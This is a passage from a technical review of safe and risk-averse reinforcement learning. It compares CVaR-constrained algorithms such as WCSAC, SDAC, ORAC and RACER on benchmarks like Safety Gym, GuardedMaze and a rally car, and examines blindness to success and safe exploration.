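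The safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC), by Kim and colleagues, looks for the smallest change to the policy that fixes all the violations at once without breaking any constraint the policy already meets. In the example, it lowers $x$ by 0.3 and $y$ by 0.4. If the step is too long for the trust region, SDAC shortens it and tries again at the next update. Kim and colleagues prove that the policy meets all constraints after finitely many updates if such a policy exists, the steps are small enough and the constraints are convex functions of the policy's parameters. The constraints are generally not convex when the policy is a neural network.

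Kim and colleagues tested this in simulation on two four-legged robots and a two-legged one, with separate constraints on balance, body height and the timing of footsteps. SDAC met all three constraints in 1.93 times fewer steps than the next-best method. WCSAC failed to meet them and earned the least reward, which they attribute to the multipliers changing at the same time as the policy. These experiments used $\alpha=1$, so they tested how the methods handle several constraints but not how they handle tails.

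The four Safety Gym tasks, each with a single constraint, are the relevant tests for tail risk. With $\alpha=0.25$, SDAC met the constraint in all four and had on average 1.78 times fewer violations during training than the next-best algorithm. Its reward ranked in the middle or higher. The off-policy method from the follow-up to *TRC* was less safe in most cases, and Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to SDAC's distributional critics.

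### Penalising disagreement between critics

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) call their on-policy method, *BCPPO*, tail-risk-aware, though it doesn't estimate the tail of the cost distribution. BCPPO trains five critics to predict the mean cost, and each critic skips a random fifth of the data at every update. It uses the standard deviation $\sigma$ of their predictions as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A formula from option pricing converts $\sigma$ into a penalty, which BCPPO adds to an action's estimated cost before multiplying the sum by $\lambda$. A PID controller sets $\lambda$ from the mean cost.

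With the default settings, the option-pricing formula in effect multiplies $\sigma$ by about 0.002. A standard deviation of 10 across the critics' predictions therefore adds the same penalty as an extra predicted cost of 0.02. When the mean cost is within budget and $\lambda$ reaches zero, the critics' disagreement has no effect.

Two of the tests support the mechanism. When Hou and colleagues removed one region of the training data and retrained the critics, the critics' disagreement identified that region better than it did when they removed the same amount of data elsewhere. In a single policy update, the penalty slightly reduced the probability of actions on which the critics disagreed.

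The main comparison, which covers seven algorithms, five tasks and five random seeds (175 runs), is harder to interpret. In no task did another algorithm have both a higher average return and a lower tail cost than BCPPO. But an algorithm can pass this test just by having the highest return or the lowest tail cost. On the Goal task, Hou and colleagues' own version of WCSAC also passes, with the lowest tail cost and a return of about zero. BCPPO did much better, with a return of 17.4 and a tail cost of 0.17 per step, while PPO with a multiplier had a return of 18.8 and a tail cost of 2.01. An algorithm that gives more weight to the costliest episodes in the data had almost the same return as BCPPO, 17.1, and a tail cost of only 0.05.

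The tail cost is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, which with 20 test episodes per policy is the cost of the worst episode. The experiment defines its own costs rather than using ones from the tasks. It assigns a small cost to large actions and adds a spike when the robot's observations exceed a threshold, which Hou and colleagues describe as a stress test, not a model of a physical hazard.

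On the two locomotion tasks, the results seem to depend mostly on who implemented the algorithms. Hou and colleagues wrote their own implementations of BCPPO and two of its rivals, all based on PPO, and these three scored between 533 and 773 with the Hopper robot. Three algorithms from an existing software library scored between 2,341 and 3,498. The Ant robot shows a similar gap, but $\lambda$ was above zero in only 0.1% of BCPPO's logged updates there. The disagreement penalty was therefore almost never active, so it is a less likely explanation for the gap than differences in implementation.

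Removing the penalty had mixed effects in shorter runs on three tasks. BCPPO's controller for $\lambda$ stops adding up past violations while $\lambda$ is at its upper or lower limit. Without this rule, the tail cost rose in all three tasks, from 0.41 to 0.67 on Button. Results varied too much between seeds to establish a significant difference.

### Safe Langevin's results

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* reports tests on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25, $\alpha=0.5$ and five seeds. SL-SAC had the lowest mean cost in seven of them, including a tie with WCSAC at zero. Six of these were speed-limit tasks. Four of the ten tasks, with mean return first and mean cost second, give an idea of the range:

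| Task | SL-SAC | WCSAC (quantile) | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,104 / 3.6 | 2,846 / 10.6 | 1,707 / 13.7 |
| CarGoal1 | 22.2 / 10.1 | 10.3 / 6.8 | 11.9 / 17.3 |
| PointGoal1 | 11.0 / 16.9 | 5.5 / 3.2 | 15.0 / 20.0 |
| PointCircle1 | 46.7 / 19.2 | 36.4 / 10.7 | 71.6 / 29.0 |

SL-SAC earned about twice as much reward as WCSAC on the two Goal tasks, at a higher cost that was still within budget. It did poorly on PointCircle1, where the robot drives in circles between walls. TD3, another off-policy algorithm, earned a reward of 69.6 on that task at a cost of 4.0 in a version with a multiplier on average cost.

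The main results give only the mean cost, although the algorithm constrains CVaR. Since costs can't be negative, the CVaR is at most the mean divided by $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.5$, a mean of 12.5 or less therefore guarantees a CVaR within 25, and SL-SAC's measured means meet this condition in seven of the ten tasks. At $\alpha=0.1$, the mean would have to be 2.5 or less, which holds in only three tasks, all of them speed-limit tasks. For PointGoal1, the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ could be anywhere from 17 to 169.

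The comparison also can't show whether updating $\lambda$ from real episodes helps, because SL-SAC has different reward critics from WCSAC and a different optimiser for them, and no ablation changes only the signal for $\lambda$. One ablation varies the tail fraction $\alpha$. Lower values reduced the average cost during training while returns remained competitive, and with $\alpha=1$ the cost often fluctuated around or above the budget.

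In a driving simulator with random roads and traffic, each collision or departure from the road had a cost of 1, and the budget was 0.1 per episode. SL-SAC had the lowest average cost, but no algorithm met the budget. The paper attributes this failure to unavoidable randomness in the traffic.

### WCSAC on Safety Gym

Yang and colleagues did measure the tail, computing CVaR, again at $\alpha=0.5$, from 1,000 test episodes per algorithm. They ran 100 episodes for each of ten policies trained with different random seeds. Besides PointGoal and CarButton, they used StaticEnv, a simple task with one fixed hazard and one fixed goal. Training took 1.5 million steps in StaticEnv, where the budget was 8, and 4.5 million in each of the others, where it was 25.

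| Algorithm | StaticEnv: return | CVaR | PointGoal: return | CVaR | CarButton: return | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 0.87 | 19.1 | 28.9 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 247.1 |
| CPO | −0.63 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 50.4 | 3.6 | 116.3 |
| PPO with a multiplier | −0.76 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 30.1 | 0.5 | 35.1 |
| WCSAC, quantile, α = 0.5 | 0.40 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 20.1 |

The quantile version with $\alpha=0.5$ was the only algorithm to keep the CVaR within budget in all three tasks. In StaticEnv, the easiest task, the more flexible quantile critic gave no advantage, since the Gaussian version with the same $\alpha$ also met the budget, with a CVaR of 7.3, and got a higher reward of 0.66.

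In PointGoal, unconstrained SAC had a mean cost of 62.8 and a return of 28.9, about three times the return of the quantile version with $\alpha=0.5$. Part of this difference comes from meeting a budget of 25 at all, even when only the mean cost is constrained. The quantile version that constrained only the mean had a return of 15.5 and a CVaR of 28.7. Using $\alpha=0.5$ instead reduced the CVaR to 22.6 and the return by another 40%.

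A tighter limit on the mean cost might have lowered the CVaR just as much. PPO with a multiplier had a mean cost of 24.5 and a CVaR of 30.1, about 1.23 times the mean. If that ratio stayed the same, a mean budget of 20 would bring the CVaR down to about 25 without any estimate of the tail. The benchmark has no such run, so it doesn't show whether the CVaR constraint was worthwhile.

At $\alpha=0.5$ the "tail" is half of all episodes, so a few very bad ones barely affect its average. The quantile version's costs in PointGoal also look unusually uniform. Its mean cost was 20.8 and the worse half of episodes averaged 22.6, so the better half must have averaged 19.0. This is a small difference for a task whose layout changes every episode.

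In CarButton, the policies that came close to the budget earned almost nothing. The quantile version with $\alpha=0.5$ earned 0.6, while SAC earned 21.4 at a mean cost of 201. The quantile version that constrained only the mean earned just 1.4, and PPO with a multiplier earned 0.5, so caution about the tail isn't the main reason for the low returns. WCSAC's agents may have explored too little to find better policies within the budget. Such policies probably exist, because in tests by Kim and colleagues, SDAC with $\alpha=0.25$ met its constraint on the same kind of task and earned more than any of the other algorithms.

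## When caution stops the agent from learning

A risk-averse agent may earn little reward because every safe policy earns little, or because its caution during training kept it from finding a better safe policy. It is hard to tell which on benchmarks such as CarButton, where nobody knows the best safe policy, but in GuardedMaze, a small environment, that policy is obvious. The maze was introduced in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022), and *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy et al., 2025) adapted it to use costs and a budget.

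### A short path, a long path and a guard

In McCarthy and colleagues' version, the agent starts in the lower left of the maze and earns a reward of 16 for reaching a goal. Each of the first 32 steps reduces its reward by 1. The short path to the goal crosses a block with a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The agent can't see whether there is a guard. The long path crosses another block, where the cost is always 4. The cost budget is 5.

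If the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short path has a mean cost of $0.85\times2+0.15\times20=4.7$, which is within budget. But its CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ is 20, because the worst 5% of episodes all have a guard. For $\alpha$ of 0.15 or more, the CVaR is $2+2.7/\alpha$, so the short path violates the constraint at every $\alpha$ below 0.9. If the guard appears in only 10% of episodes, the mean falls to 3.8, but the CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ is still 20. The long path's mean and CVaR are both 4. A risk-averse agent should therefore take the long path, although it could also meet the budget by never going near either block.

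McCarthy and colleagues trained ten agents per algorithm for 500,000 steps at each guard probability, using $\alpha=0.05$ for the risk-averse agents. SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains only the mean cost, always learned the short path. WCSAC learned the long path in 60% of runs when the guard probability was 0.15, but in only 30% when it was 0.10. Agents that got stuck took neither path, so they were safe but never reached the goal.

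### Learning from one episode in twenty

One cause of such failures is easiest to see in policy-gradient methods that maximise the CVaR of the return. Here the worst outcomes are the low ones. The standard method, which Tamar, Glassner and Mannor published in 2015, runs $N$ episodes with returns $R_i$, finds the return $\hat q$ that a fraction $\alpha$ of them don't exceed, and changes the policy in the direction

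$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le\hat q}(R_i-\hat q)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau_i).$$

The last factor is the direction that makes the actions of episode $i$ more likely. Since $R_i-\hat q$ is never positive, the update makes the actions of the worst episodes less likely, with a stronger push for worse episodes. The other episodes contribute no term to the update, so with $N=400$ and $\alpha=0.05$ the agent learns from only 20 of the 400 episodes it runs.

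Greenberg and colleagues prove that if an algorithm could sample episodes directly from the tail and had the exact value of $\hat q$, the variance of this gradient would fall by a factor of at least $1/\alpha$, which is 20 here. CVaR constraints on cost have the same weakness. Tangri and Calliess point out that this weakness can persist even where CVaR itself is easy to estimate. If the costs in the tail are only slightly above VaR, a few episodes give an accurate CVaR, but the gradient depends on the small differences between those costs and VaR and stays noisy.

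### Blindness to success

Discarding data slows learning, and can stop it altogether if the discarded episodes are the best ones. The original GuardedMaze has no separate cost. In 20% of episodes, a guard is present and deducts an exponentially distributed penalty, with a mean of 32, from the agent's return. The penalty averages 6.4 over all episodes, which is less than the agent would lose by taking the extra steps on the long path, so the short path is best on average. In the worst 5% of short-path episodes, however, the penalty averages about 76. An agent that wanders without reaching either the guard or the goal loses only 32.

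The CVaR policy gradient with $\alpha=0.05$ soon learned to avoid the short path. By about the 15th update, up to half of the training episodes reached the goal by the long path. None of these episodes was among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never learned from them. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

Soon there was nothing left to learn from at all. After about ten updates, the worst 5% of episodes in most batches had all ended with a return of exactly −32. Then $R_i=\hat q$ for every episode in the sum, and the gradient is zero. Greenberg and colleagues prove that an agent is very unlikely to escape from such a flat tail. If a fraction $\beta>\alpha$ of episodes share the lowest return, the probability that the algorithm sees a better return in its tail at any of the next $n$ updates is at most

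$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

For $\beta=0.25$, $\alpha=0.05$, $N=400$ and a million updates, this is about one in eighty million. Running more episodes per update makes escape less likely, because the worst 5% of a larger batch is more likely to consist entirely of failures.

After training, the stuck agent had a mean return of −32 and a CVaR of −32, while a risk-neutral agent had a mean of 4 and a CVaR of −63. The stuck agent therefore did better than the risk-neutral one on CVaR, the measure it was maximising, but the long path would have given it a CVaR of about −7.

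Learning the whole distribution of returns didn't help. Greenberg and colleagues also trained an agent that used a quantile critic to choose actions by the CVaR of their returns, and it ended with the same −32. A quantile critic learns from every step, but the agent still judged actions by their lowest returns, which in this maze came from failing to reach the goal.

WCSAC should be less prone to blindness to success because it applies CVaR only to costs. Its reward critics predict the expected return, so reaching the goal raises their predictions even when the episode's costs are low. Something else probably explains its failures in the maze with costs.

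### Overestimates that persist

McCarthy and colleagues suggest that WCSAC overestimates the cost of the long path. Suppose its critic predicts a CVaR of 8 for that path when the true value is 4. The prediction exceeds the budget of 5, so the policy avoids the path and gathers no new data about it, and the error remains. Underestimates tend to get corrected because the agent gathers data on the paths it takes. If the critic predicts 2 for the short path, the agent takes it, eventually meets a guard, and the prediction rises. Gao and colleagues, who developed MICE, also note that underestimating costs generally encourages exploration while overestimating them discourages it, and they therefore consider overestimation useful in dangerous regions.

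McCarthy and colleagues inferred this explanation from the agents' behaviour and didn't measure the critic's error on the long path. It can be reconciled with the finding that cost critics usually underestimate costs, because Wu, Tang and colleagues measured that bias on episodes the policy had run, as did Li and colleagues. A policy that prefers low predicted costs will mostly encounter underestimates, while overestimates persist on the routes it avoids, where this kind of measurement can't detect them.

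Perhaps WCSAC did worse with a rarer guard because its critic needs longer to learn that the short path is dangerous, and by then the policy is less random and less likely to find the long one. Overestimating the long path's cost doesn't by itself explain the result, since that cost is 4 in both cases.

### Starting risk-neutral and tightening the tail fraction

An obvious remedy for blindness to success is to begin with all the episodes and narrow the tail later. Greenberg and colleagues use a tail fraction that falls in a straight line from 1 to its target:

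$$\alpha_m=\max\Big(\alpha,\;1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8M}\Big),$$

where $m$ is the current update and $M$ the total number. With $\alpha=0.05$ and 250 updates, the agent learns from the worst 52.5% of episodes at update 100 and from the worst 5% from update 200 on.

Used alone, this schedule failed in the maze. While $\alpha_m$ was high, the agent saw successful episodes on both paths and learned the short path because it was better on average. By the time $\alpha_m$ had fallen far enough to make the short path unattractive, the agent no longer took the long path and so couldn't learn it. According to Greenberg and colleagues, starting from a fully trained risk-neutral policy leads to the same result.

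The schedule worked only with a sampler that makes training more dangerous. The sampler controls how often the guard appears and how much it charges on average, and after each batch it moves these settings towards the ones that produced the worst returns. It draws 80% of episodes from the harsher settings and the rest from the original ones. The algorithm then reweights the episodes to correct for the change, but it limits the weights to between 1/5 and 5, so episodes with high charges probably still count for more than they should. The short path therefore looks bad early on, while the agent still takes the long path often enough to learn it. This combination, called CeSoR, learned the long path, with a mean return of 2 and a CVaR of −7. With the sampler alone, the agent still failed to learn from its successful episodes.

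CeSoR also did better in two other simulations with $\alpha=0.01$. In one, a car had to follow an erratic driver who on rare occasions braked hard. The CVaR of CeSoR's losses was 28% lower than that of the plain methods, and the plain CVaR gradient did worse than a risk-neutral agent even on CVaR. In the other, the agent rented servers to handle user requests. The agent trained with the plain CVaR gradient learned to keep eight servers running all the time. CeSoR usually ran five and added more when demand surged, which lowered the CVaR of its losses by 17% compared with the plain CVaR gradient and 44% compared with the risk-neutral agent.

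This remedy involves a lot of risk during training. The agent isn't fully risk-averse until 80% of training is over, and the sampler exposes it to more danger than it would normally meet. Neither matters in a simulator, but both could matter on real roads, where Greenberg and colleagues give the example of controlling the conditions by collecting more driving data at the riskiest hours of the day.

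### Capping the returns of good episodes

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every episode but limit how much a good one can count. Their algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(R,K)],$$

where $K$ is the cap.

Suppose the long path always returns −4, and the short path returns 8 minus any payment to the guard. Without a cap, the short path averages $8-6.4=1.6$, which is better than the long path. With returns capped at −4, a short-path episode counts as −4 if there is no guard and −26 on average if there is one. The short path's average falls to about −8.4, so the long path is now better. Episodes in which the agent never reaches the goal still score far below −4, so successful episodes on the long path do affect the gradient.

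Mead and colleagues prove that if $K$ equals the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that maximises the capped average also has the best CVaR. For any policy, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes contributes at most $\alpha$ times the policy's CVaR to the capped average, and the remaining episodes contribute at most $(1-\alpha)K$. The policy with the best CVaR reaches both limits.

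Nobody knows that VaR in advance, so the algorithm gradually moves $K$ towards the VaR of its current policy, without letting $K$ fall below a chosen minimum. A safe minimum is the CVaR of some known policy, such as one that does nothing.

In a harder version of the maze, every step adds 1 to the total cost without limit, so doing nothing is much worse than taking the short path. With $\alpha=0.05$, all six runs of return capping learned the long path. A version of PPO that trains only on the worst episodes learned it in two of six runs, and agents trained with the plain CVaR gradient never reached the goal.

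The result depended on the minimum cap. In the mazes, setting the minimum to the theoretically correct VaR led the agent to the short path. With a much lower minimum, all reasonably successful episodes counted the same at first, so the agent had no reason to prefer the short path and explored enough to find the longer one. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft had to avoid a landing area with a large random reward, the minimum based on doing nothing didn't work consistently. Mead and colleagues instead used the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, which they first had to train for 400,000 steps without protection against bad outcomes.

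Otherwise, return capping isn't designed to send the agent into danger, but it doesn't limit danger during training either. The experiments measured how quickly the policy improved, not how often the agent met the guard while learning.

### Adding a quantile gradient

CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use this to write the same objective in two ways and train on a mixture:

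$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)+\omega\cdot\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha q_u(R)\,du,$$

where $q_u(R)$ is the return that a fraction $u$ of episodes don't exceed. Both terms have the same value, so the mixture doesn't change which policy is best. The advantage is that an algorithm can learn the second term one step at a time, using all the data.

The algorithm trains a critic to predict the quantiles of the future return from each state. At the start of an episode, it picks a random fraction $u$ between 0 and $\alpha$ and uses the corresponding quantile as the target. If the target is −10 and the first step has a reward of −1, the remaining target is −9 (ignoring discounting). The algorithm then finds which quantile of the next state's predicted return matches −9, and continues from there. At each step, it favours actions that make the agent less likely to fall short of the target, so successful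 episodes also contribute to learning.

Luo and Delage ran ten seeds per method in a similar maze, with $\alpha=0.1$ and only 20 episodes per update. The plain CVaR gradient therefore learned from just two episodes per update, and it failed. The quantile method quickly settled on the long path. Return capping earned high returns but didn't find the long path in every run. Luo and Delage set the cap to its theoretically correct value, which worked badly in Mead and colleagues' mazes, and this may explain part of the difference.

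In Lunar Lander, only the quantile method landed on the safe side almost every time. The third task was to balance a pole on a cart, with random rewards in part of the track. The quantile method earned a high return there and reliably avoided the random rewards. Return capping also earned a high return but didn't reliably avoid them, and the plain CVaR gradient avoided them but learned slowly.

It is not known whether the quantile updates converge to the best policy from any starting point. Luo and Delage suggest shrinking $\omega$ to zero over training, which leaves the ordinary CVaR gradient at the end. As with return capping, the agent follows its current policy while learning, and nothing limits the harm it does. Learning faster could reduce the total number of dangerous episodes, but Luo and Delage didn't measure this.

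*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (Jeong and Hong, 2026) independently compares methods on a financial problem in which the agent chooses one of ten dates to cash in an option. With $\alpha=0.2$, the plain CVaR gradient collapsed in 13 of the 120 main runs, meaning that the agent cashed in almost immediately. Return capping, quantile gradients, and Jeong and Hong's own method never collapsed. Their method, which also lowers the tail fraction from 1, had the highest average CVaR. Their test of this schedule also changed another setting, so the schedule's own contribution is unknown.

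The plain gradient uses only the payoff on the date the agent cashed in, so an agent that always cashes in at once never learns what waiting would have paid. Jeong and Hong's method learns from the payoffs on all ten dates, which is possible because the agent's choices don't affect market prices. In a maze, an agent has to take a path to learn its cost. The option problem also has no separate cost, so the results don't show whether better gradients would help an agent that avoids an action because it overestimates the cost.

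### ORAC: trying what the critics disagree about

Such an agent has to try the action. Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), the algorithm that McCarthy and colleagues tested in the maze, adds a separate exploration policy to WCSAC. ORAC rebuilds this policy at every time step and uses it to choose actions during training, while WCSAC's target policy still learns in the usual way.

It first computes an optimistic estimate of the reward by adding a multiple of the standard deviation of the reward critics' predictions to their mean. CAL uses the same formula to compute a pessimistic estimate of cost. In the maze the multiple is 3, so if two reward critics predict 6 and 10, the estimate is 14.

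ORAC trains an ensemble of quantile critics for cost. At each quantile level, it takes the critics' mean prediction and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation. It then averages the results over the worst fraction $\alpha$ to get an optimistic CVaR. Suppose two critics predict a CVaR of 4 and 8 for the long path, with the same difference at every quantile in the tail. Their mean is 6, which is over the budget of 5. Subtracting twice their standard deviation of 2 gives 2, which is within budget. If both critics have learned about the guard and predict 20 for the short path, their standard deviation is zero and the estimate stays at 20. ORAC is therefore optimistic about epistemic uncertainty but still averse to aleatoric uncertainty.

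Next, it adjusts the weight on cost. With $\hat\Gamma$ for the optimistic CVaR, the weight is

$$\bar\lambda=\max\big(0,\;\lambda-(d-\hat\Gamma)\big).$$

For $\lambda=4$ and $d=5$, the weight is 1 on the long path and 19 on the short path. Cost matters less where the optimistic estimate is within budget and more where it isn't.

Finally, ORAC finds the direction in which a small change to the target policy's average action would most increase the optimistic reward minus $\bar\lambda$ times the optimistic CVaR. It shifts the average in that direction and draws an action around the new average, with the same amount of randomness as before. The shift starts at four standard deviations of the target policy and shrinks linearly to zero by the end of training, so early on the agent can take actions that its target policy would hardly ever choose.

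In the maze, ORAC found the long path in all ten runs when the guard probability was 0.15 and in eight of ten when it was 0.10. WCSAC found it in six and three runs, respectively. With so few runs, differences this large would occur by chance 9% and 7% of the time if the two algorithms were equally good. Together, the two results are fairly convincing evidence that ORAC explores this maze better.

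The evidence that ORAC also learns faster than WCSAC is weaker. At the higher guard probability, McCarthy and colleagues report averages of 230,000 steps for ORAC and 308,000 for WCSAC, but they count each failed run as 500,000 steps. WCSAC's six successful runs must therefore have averaged 180,000 steps, fewer than ORAC's. At the lower probability, successful runs averaged about 204,000 steps for ORAC and 250,000 for WCSAC.

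### ORAC beyond the maze

McCarthy and colleagues also compared the two algorithms on PointGoal1 and PointButton1 from Safety-Gymnasium. They shortened the episodes to 400 steps, set the budget to 10 and trained ten agents of each kind for 5 million steps. The CVaR in each row uses the tail fraction that the agent was trained with:

| Task and α | WCSAC: return | CVaR | ORAC: return | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
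| PointGoal1, 0.5 | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 8.7 ± 2.0 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
| PointGoal1, 0.25 | 32.1 ± 1.3 | 10.6 ± 5.4 | 32.8 ± 2.4 | 10.0 ± 2.9 |
| PointButton1, 0.5 | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 11.9 ± 2.8 | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 9.6 ± 3.5 |
| PointButton1, 0.25 | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 11.4 ± 2.8 | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 12.7 ± 4.7 |

Every difference between the algorithms is smaller than the spread of ORAC's results. ORAC's clearest gain is on PointButton1 at $\alpha=0.5$, where its average CVaR was within budget and WCSAC's wasn't. At $\alpha=0.25$ on the same task, ORAC got more reward than WCSAC but went further over budget.

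How the algorithm calculated CVaR mattered more than how it explored. For these tasks, McCarthy and colleagues replaced WCSAC's average of the top quantiles with the two-level method of Kim, Cho and colleagues, which learns a threshold for the tail. In a separate test on PointButton1 with five seeds, this change alone cut WCSAC's CVaR from 25.8 to 13.0. Li and colleagues also found that optimistic exploration had little effect on navigation tasks.

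CityLearn simulates a building's energy use. The agent must keep the indoor temperature close to a set point for a simulated month while drawing little electricity from the grid. Random power cuts can last for hours, leaving the building with only its solar panels and battery. The agent can't prevent a power cut, but it can prepare by charging the battery. The cost depends on the indoor temperature, the budget is 720, and $\alpha$ is 0.05.

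| Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR | Share of outage steps with temperature violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | −606 | 773 | 861 | 0.73 |
| WCSAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 | 0.70 |
| ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 | 0.65 |

Both risk-averse algorithms kept the CVaR within budget. ORAC lost 8% less reward than WCSAC and kept the temperature in range more often during power cuts. Its reward improvement was larger, relative to the variation between runs, than in Safety-Gymnasium. Both algorithms still lost more than twice as much reward as SAC-Lagrangian. Only part of that gap comes from protecting the tail, because SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the budget even on mean cost.

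McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a policy that is safe once training is over. The way it explores makes some extra harm likely. If two critics predict costs of 4 and 8 for a route the agent has hardly tried, ORAC would try the route whether the true cost is 4 or 20. Li and colleagues found that ORAC-style exploration raised training costs on speed-limit tasks and led to many more unsafe events in a driving simulator than a version that limits the expected cost of exploring.

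## Limiting harm while the agent collects data

Yang and colleagues concede that WCSAC can't ensure safe training, since it starts with no knowledge of the environment. In their 2021 experiments on two simple navigation tasks, a smaller tail fraction reduced violations during training, but early on an agent could still drive into a hazard and get stuck there.

In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish limiting the final policy's cost from limiting the cost incurred during training. Training produces a series of policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$. The usual constraint limits only the expected cost of the last one, $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$, while the cost incurred during training is proportional to $\sum_i J_c(\pi_i)$. For them, the main goal of safe exploration is to keep this sum low while still learning a policy with a high return. They also aim to avoid intermediate policies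 that have a low average cost but occasionally a disastrous episode.

### RACER: disagreement as a risk

RACER, Stachowicz and Levine's method for the rally car, treats lack of data as a risk in its own right. It has no separate cost, so failures appear as low returns. The reward is the car's speed towards the next checkpoint, and a car that rolls over earns nothing more until someone resets it. RACER trains an ensemble of categorical critics to predict the distribution of returns, then averages the probabilities they assign to each level of return. The policy maximises the CVaR of the averaged distribution.

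Suppose one critic predicts that full throttle will certainly return 100, and another predicts an 80% chance of 100 and a 20% chance of a rollover, which returns 0. At $\alpha=0.1$, their CVaRs are 100 and 0, which average 50. In an equal mixture of the two predictions, a rollover has a probability of 10%, so rollovers fill the entire worst tenth of outcomes and the CVaR is 0, although the mean return is 90.

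Stachowicz and Levine prove that the CVaR of the mixture is never higher than the average of the critics' own CVaRs, because the mixture's tail can come mostly from the most pessimistic critic. Averaging the critics' quantiles instead of their probabilities would give a CVaR of exactly 50, with no penalty for disagreement.

Disagreement doesn't always lower the CVaR, though. If the second critic predicted a 10% chance of a rollover, the critics' CVaRs would still average 50, but rollovers would make up only half of the mixture's tail, so the mixture's CVaR would also be 50. Stachowicz and Levine give a similar example. They also prove an upper limit on the penalty that depends on how far the critics' tails are from the mixture's tail. In tests on randomly generated distributions, the penalty followed this distance closely.

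The mixture also doesn't show why a rollover has a probability of 10%. Two critics that both predict a 10% chance produce the same mixture as the two in the first example, so the policy avoids known and suspected dangers equally. Hou and colleagues also describe RACER as exposing the policy to both kinds of uncertainty at once. Two steps before the end of one simulated rollover, only one critic in the ensemble predicted the danger. The mean prediction stayed high, but the CVaR fell sharply.

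The critics may make similar predictions for an action only because none of them has any data on it. RACER therefore adds a term to their training that widens the predicted distributions for actions the car isn't yet allowed to take and narrows them for actions it is allowed to take. A wider distribution usually has a lower CVaR, so unfamiliar actions look worse even when the critics' predictions are similar.

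### Raising the speed limit

The second part of RACER is a limit on the car's speed, which starts low. If $m$ is the middle of the allowed range and $h$ is half its width, a request for speed $a$ becomes

$$m+h\tanh\Big(\frac{a-m}{h}\Big).$$

With an allowed range of 0 to 2 metres per second, a requested speed of 1.5 becomes 1.46, and a requested speed of 4 becomes 1.995. Speeds well inside the range hardly change, and the resulting speed can never exceed the limit.

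RACER adjusts the speed limit in the direction that increases the CVaR. When the critics' predictions agree that driving slightly faster would increase the reward, the limit rises. When the predictions differ, or indicate a rollover, the CVaR is lower at speeds above the limit, so the limit stops rising. Each increase lets the car collect data at slightly higher speeds, which can bring the critics' predictions for those speeds into agreement.

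The designer has to know in advance which actions are cautious. This is easy for a car, because driving slowly is usually safe. Stachowicz and Levine say a do-nothing policy is often easy to construct, but acknowledge that some settings have no such safe region.

### The rally car and its simulated versions

The real car was one-tenth of full size and learned to drive a figure-eight course outdoors on uneven ground. It observed its own motion and the directions to the next two checkpoints, which it located by GPS. The experiment compared it with FastRLAP, an earlier system that uses a SAC-based learning method and doesn't account for risk. Training lasted about twenty minutes.

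FastRLAP had four failures during training, two of them at more than 2 metres per second. RACER had two, both at lower speeds. Six failures are very few to compare, and if both methods failed equally often, RACER would have two or fewer of the six about a third of the time. RACER also ended up faster, at 3.32 metres per second against FastRLAP's 2.92, and completed a lap in 5.2 seconds against FastRLAP's 5.9.

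The simulations provide much more data. A car drove on flat or bumpy ground towards random goals, and a two-legged robot, Cheetah, had to run without tipping over. Each method trained for 250,000 steps with five random seeds. The table gives the average number of failures during training and the speed of the final policy:

| Method | Flat: failures | Speed | Bumpy: failures | Speed | Cheetah: failures | Speed |
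|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 | 152 | 7.67 |
| SAC with a multiplier on failures | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 | 80 | 7.45 |
| SAC with a safety critic | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 | 63 | 5.12 |
| WCSAC, Gaussian | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 | 14 | 0.03 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 | 11 | 9.61 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 | 23 | 9.49 |
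| RACER without action limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 | 26 | 9.35 |

RACER had 76% fewer failures than SAC on flat ground and 72% fewer on bumpy ground, and its final policy was faster on both. The gain in speed is less certain than the drop in failures. On bumpy ground, the gain was 0.36 metres per second, while the standard deviation across runs was 0.23 for SAC and 0.30 for RACER.

WCSAC shows that a tail measure alone can do little for training. In this comparison, it used a Gaussian critic of returns, and its training was unstable. It had more failures than SAC on bumpy ground, and it had few failures in Cheetah because the robot barely moved.

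RACER's policy also learned to recover. When a rollover was likely, it steered in the direction of the roll, as experienced off-road drivers do.

### Why caution made the car faster

Avoiding risk during training need not make an agent slower. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that crashes are outliers the critic has to fit as well as ordinary returns, so having fewer crashes in the data lets it estimate ordinary returns better and earlier. SAC's critics may be affected most, because they minimise squared error, which is very sensitive to outliers.

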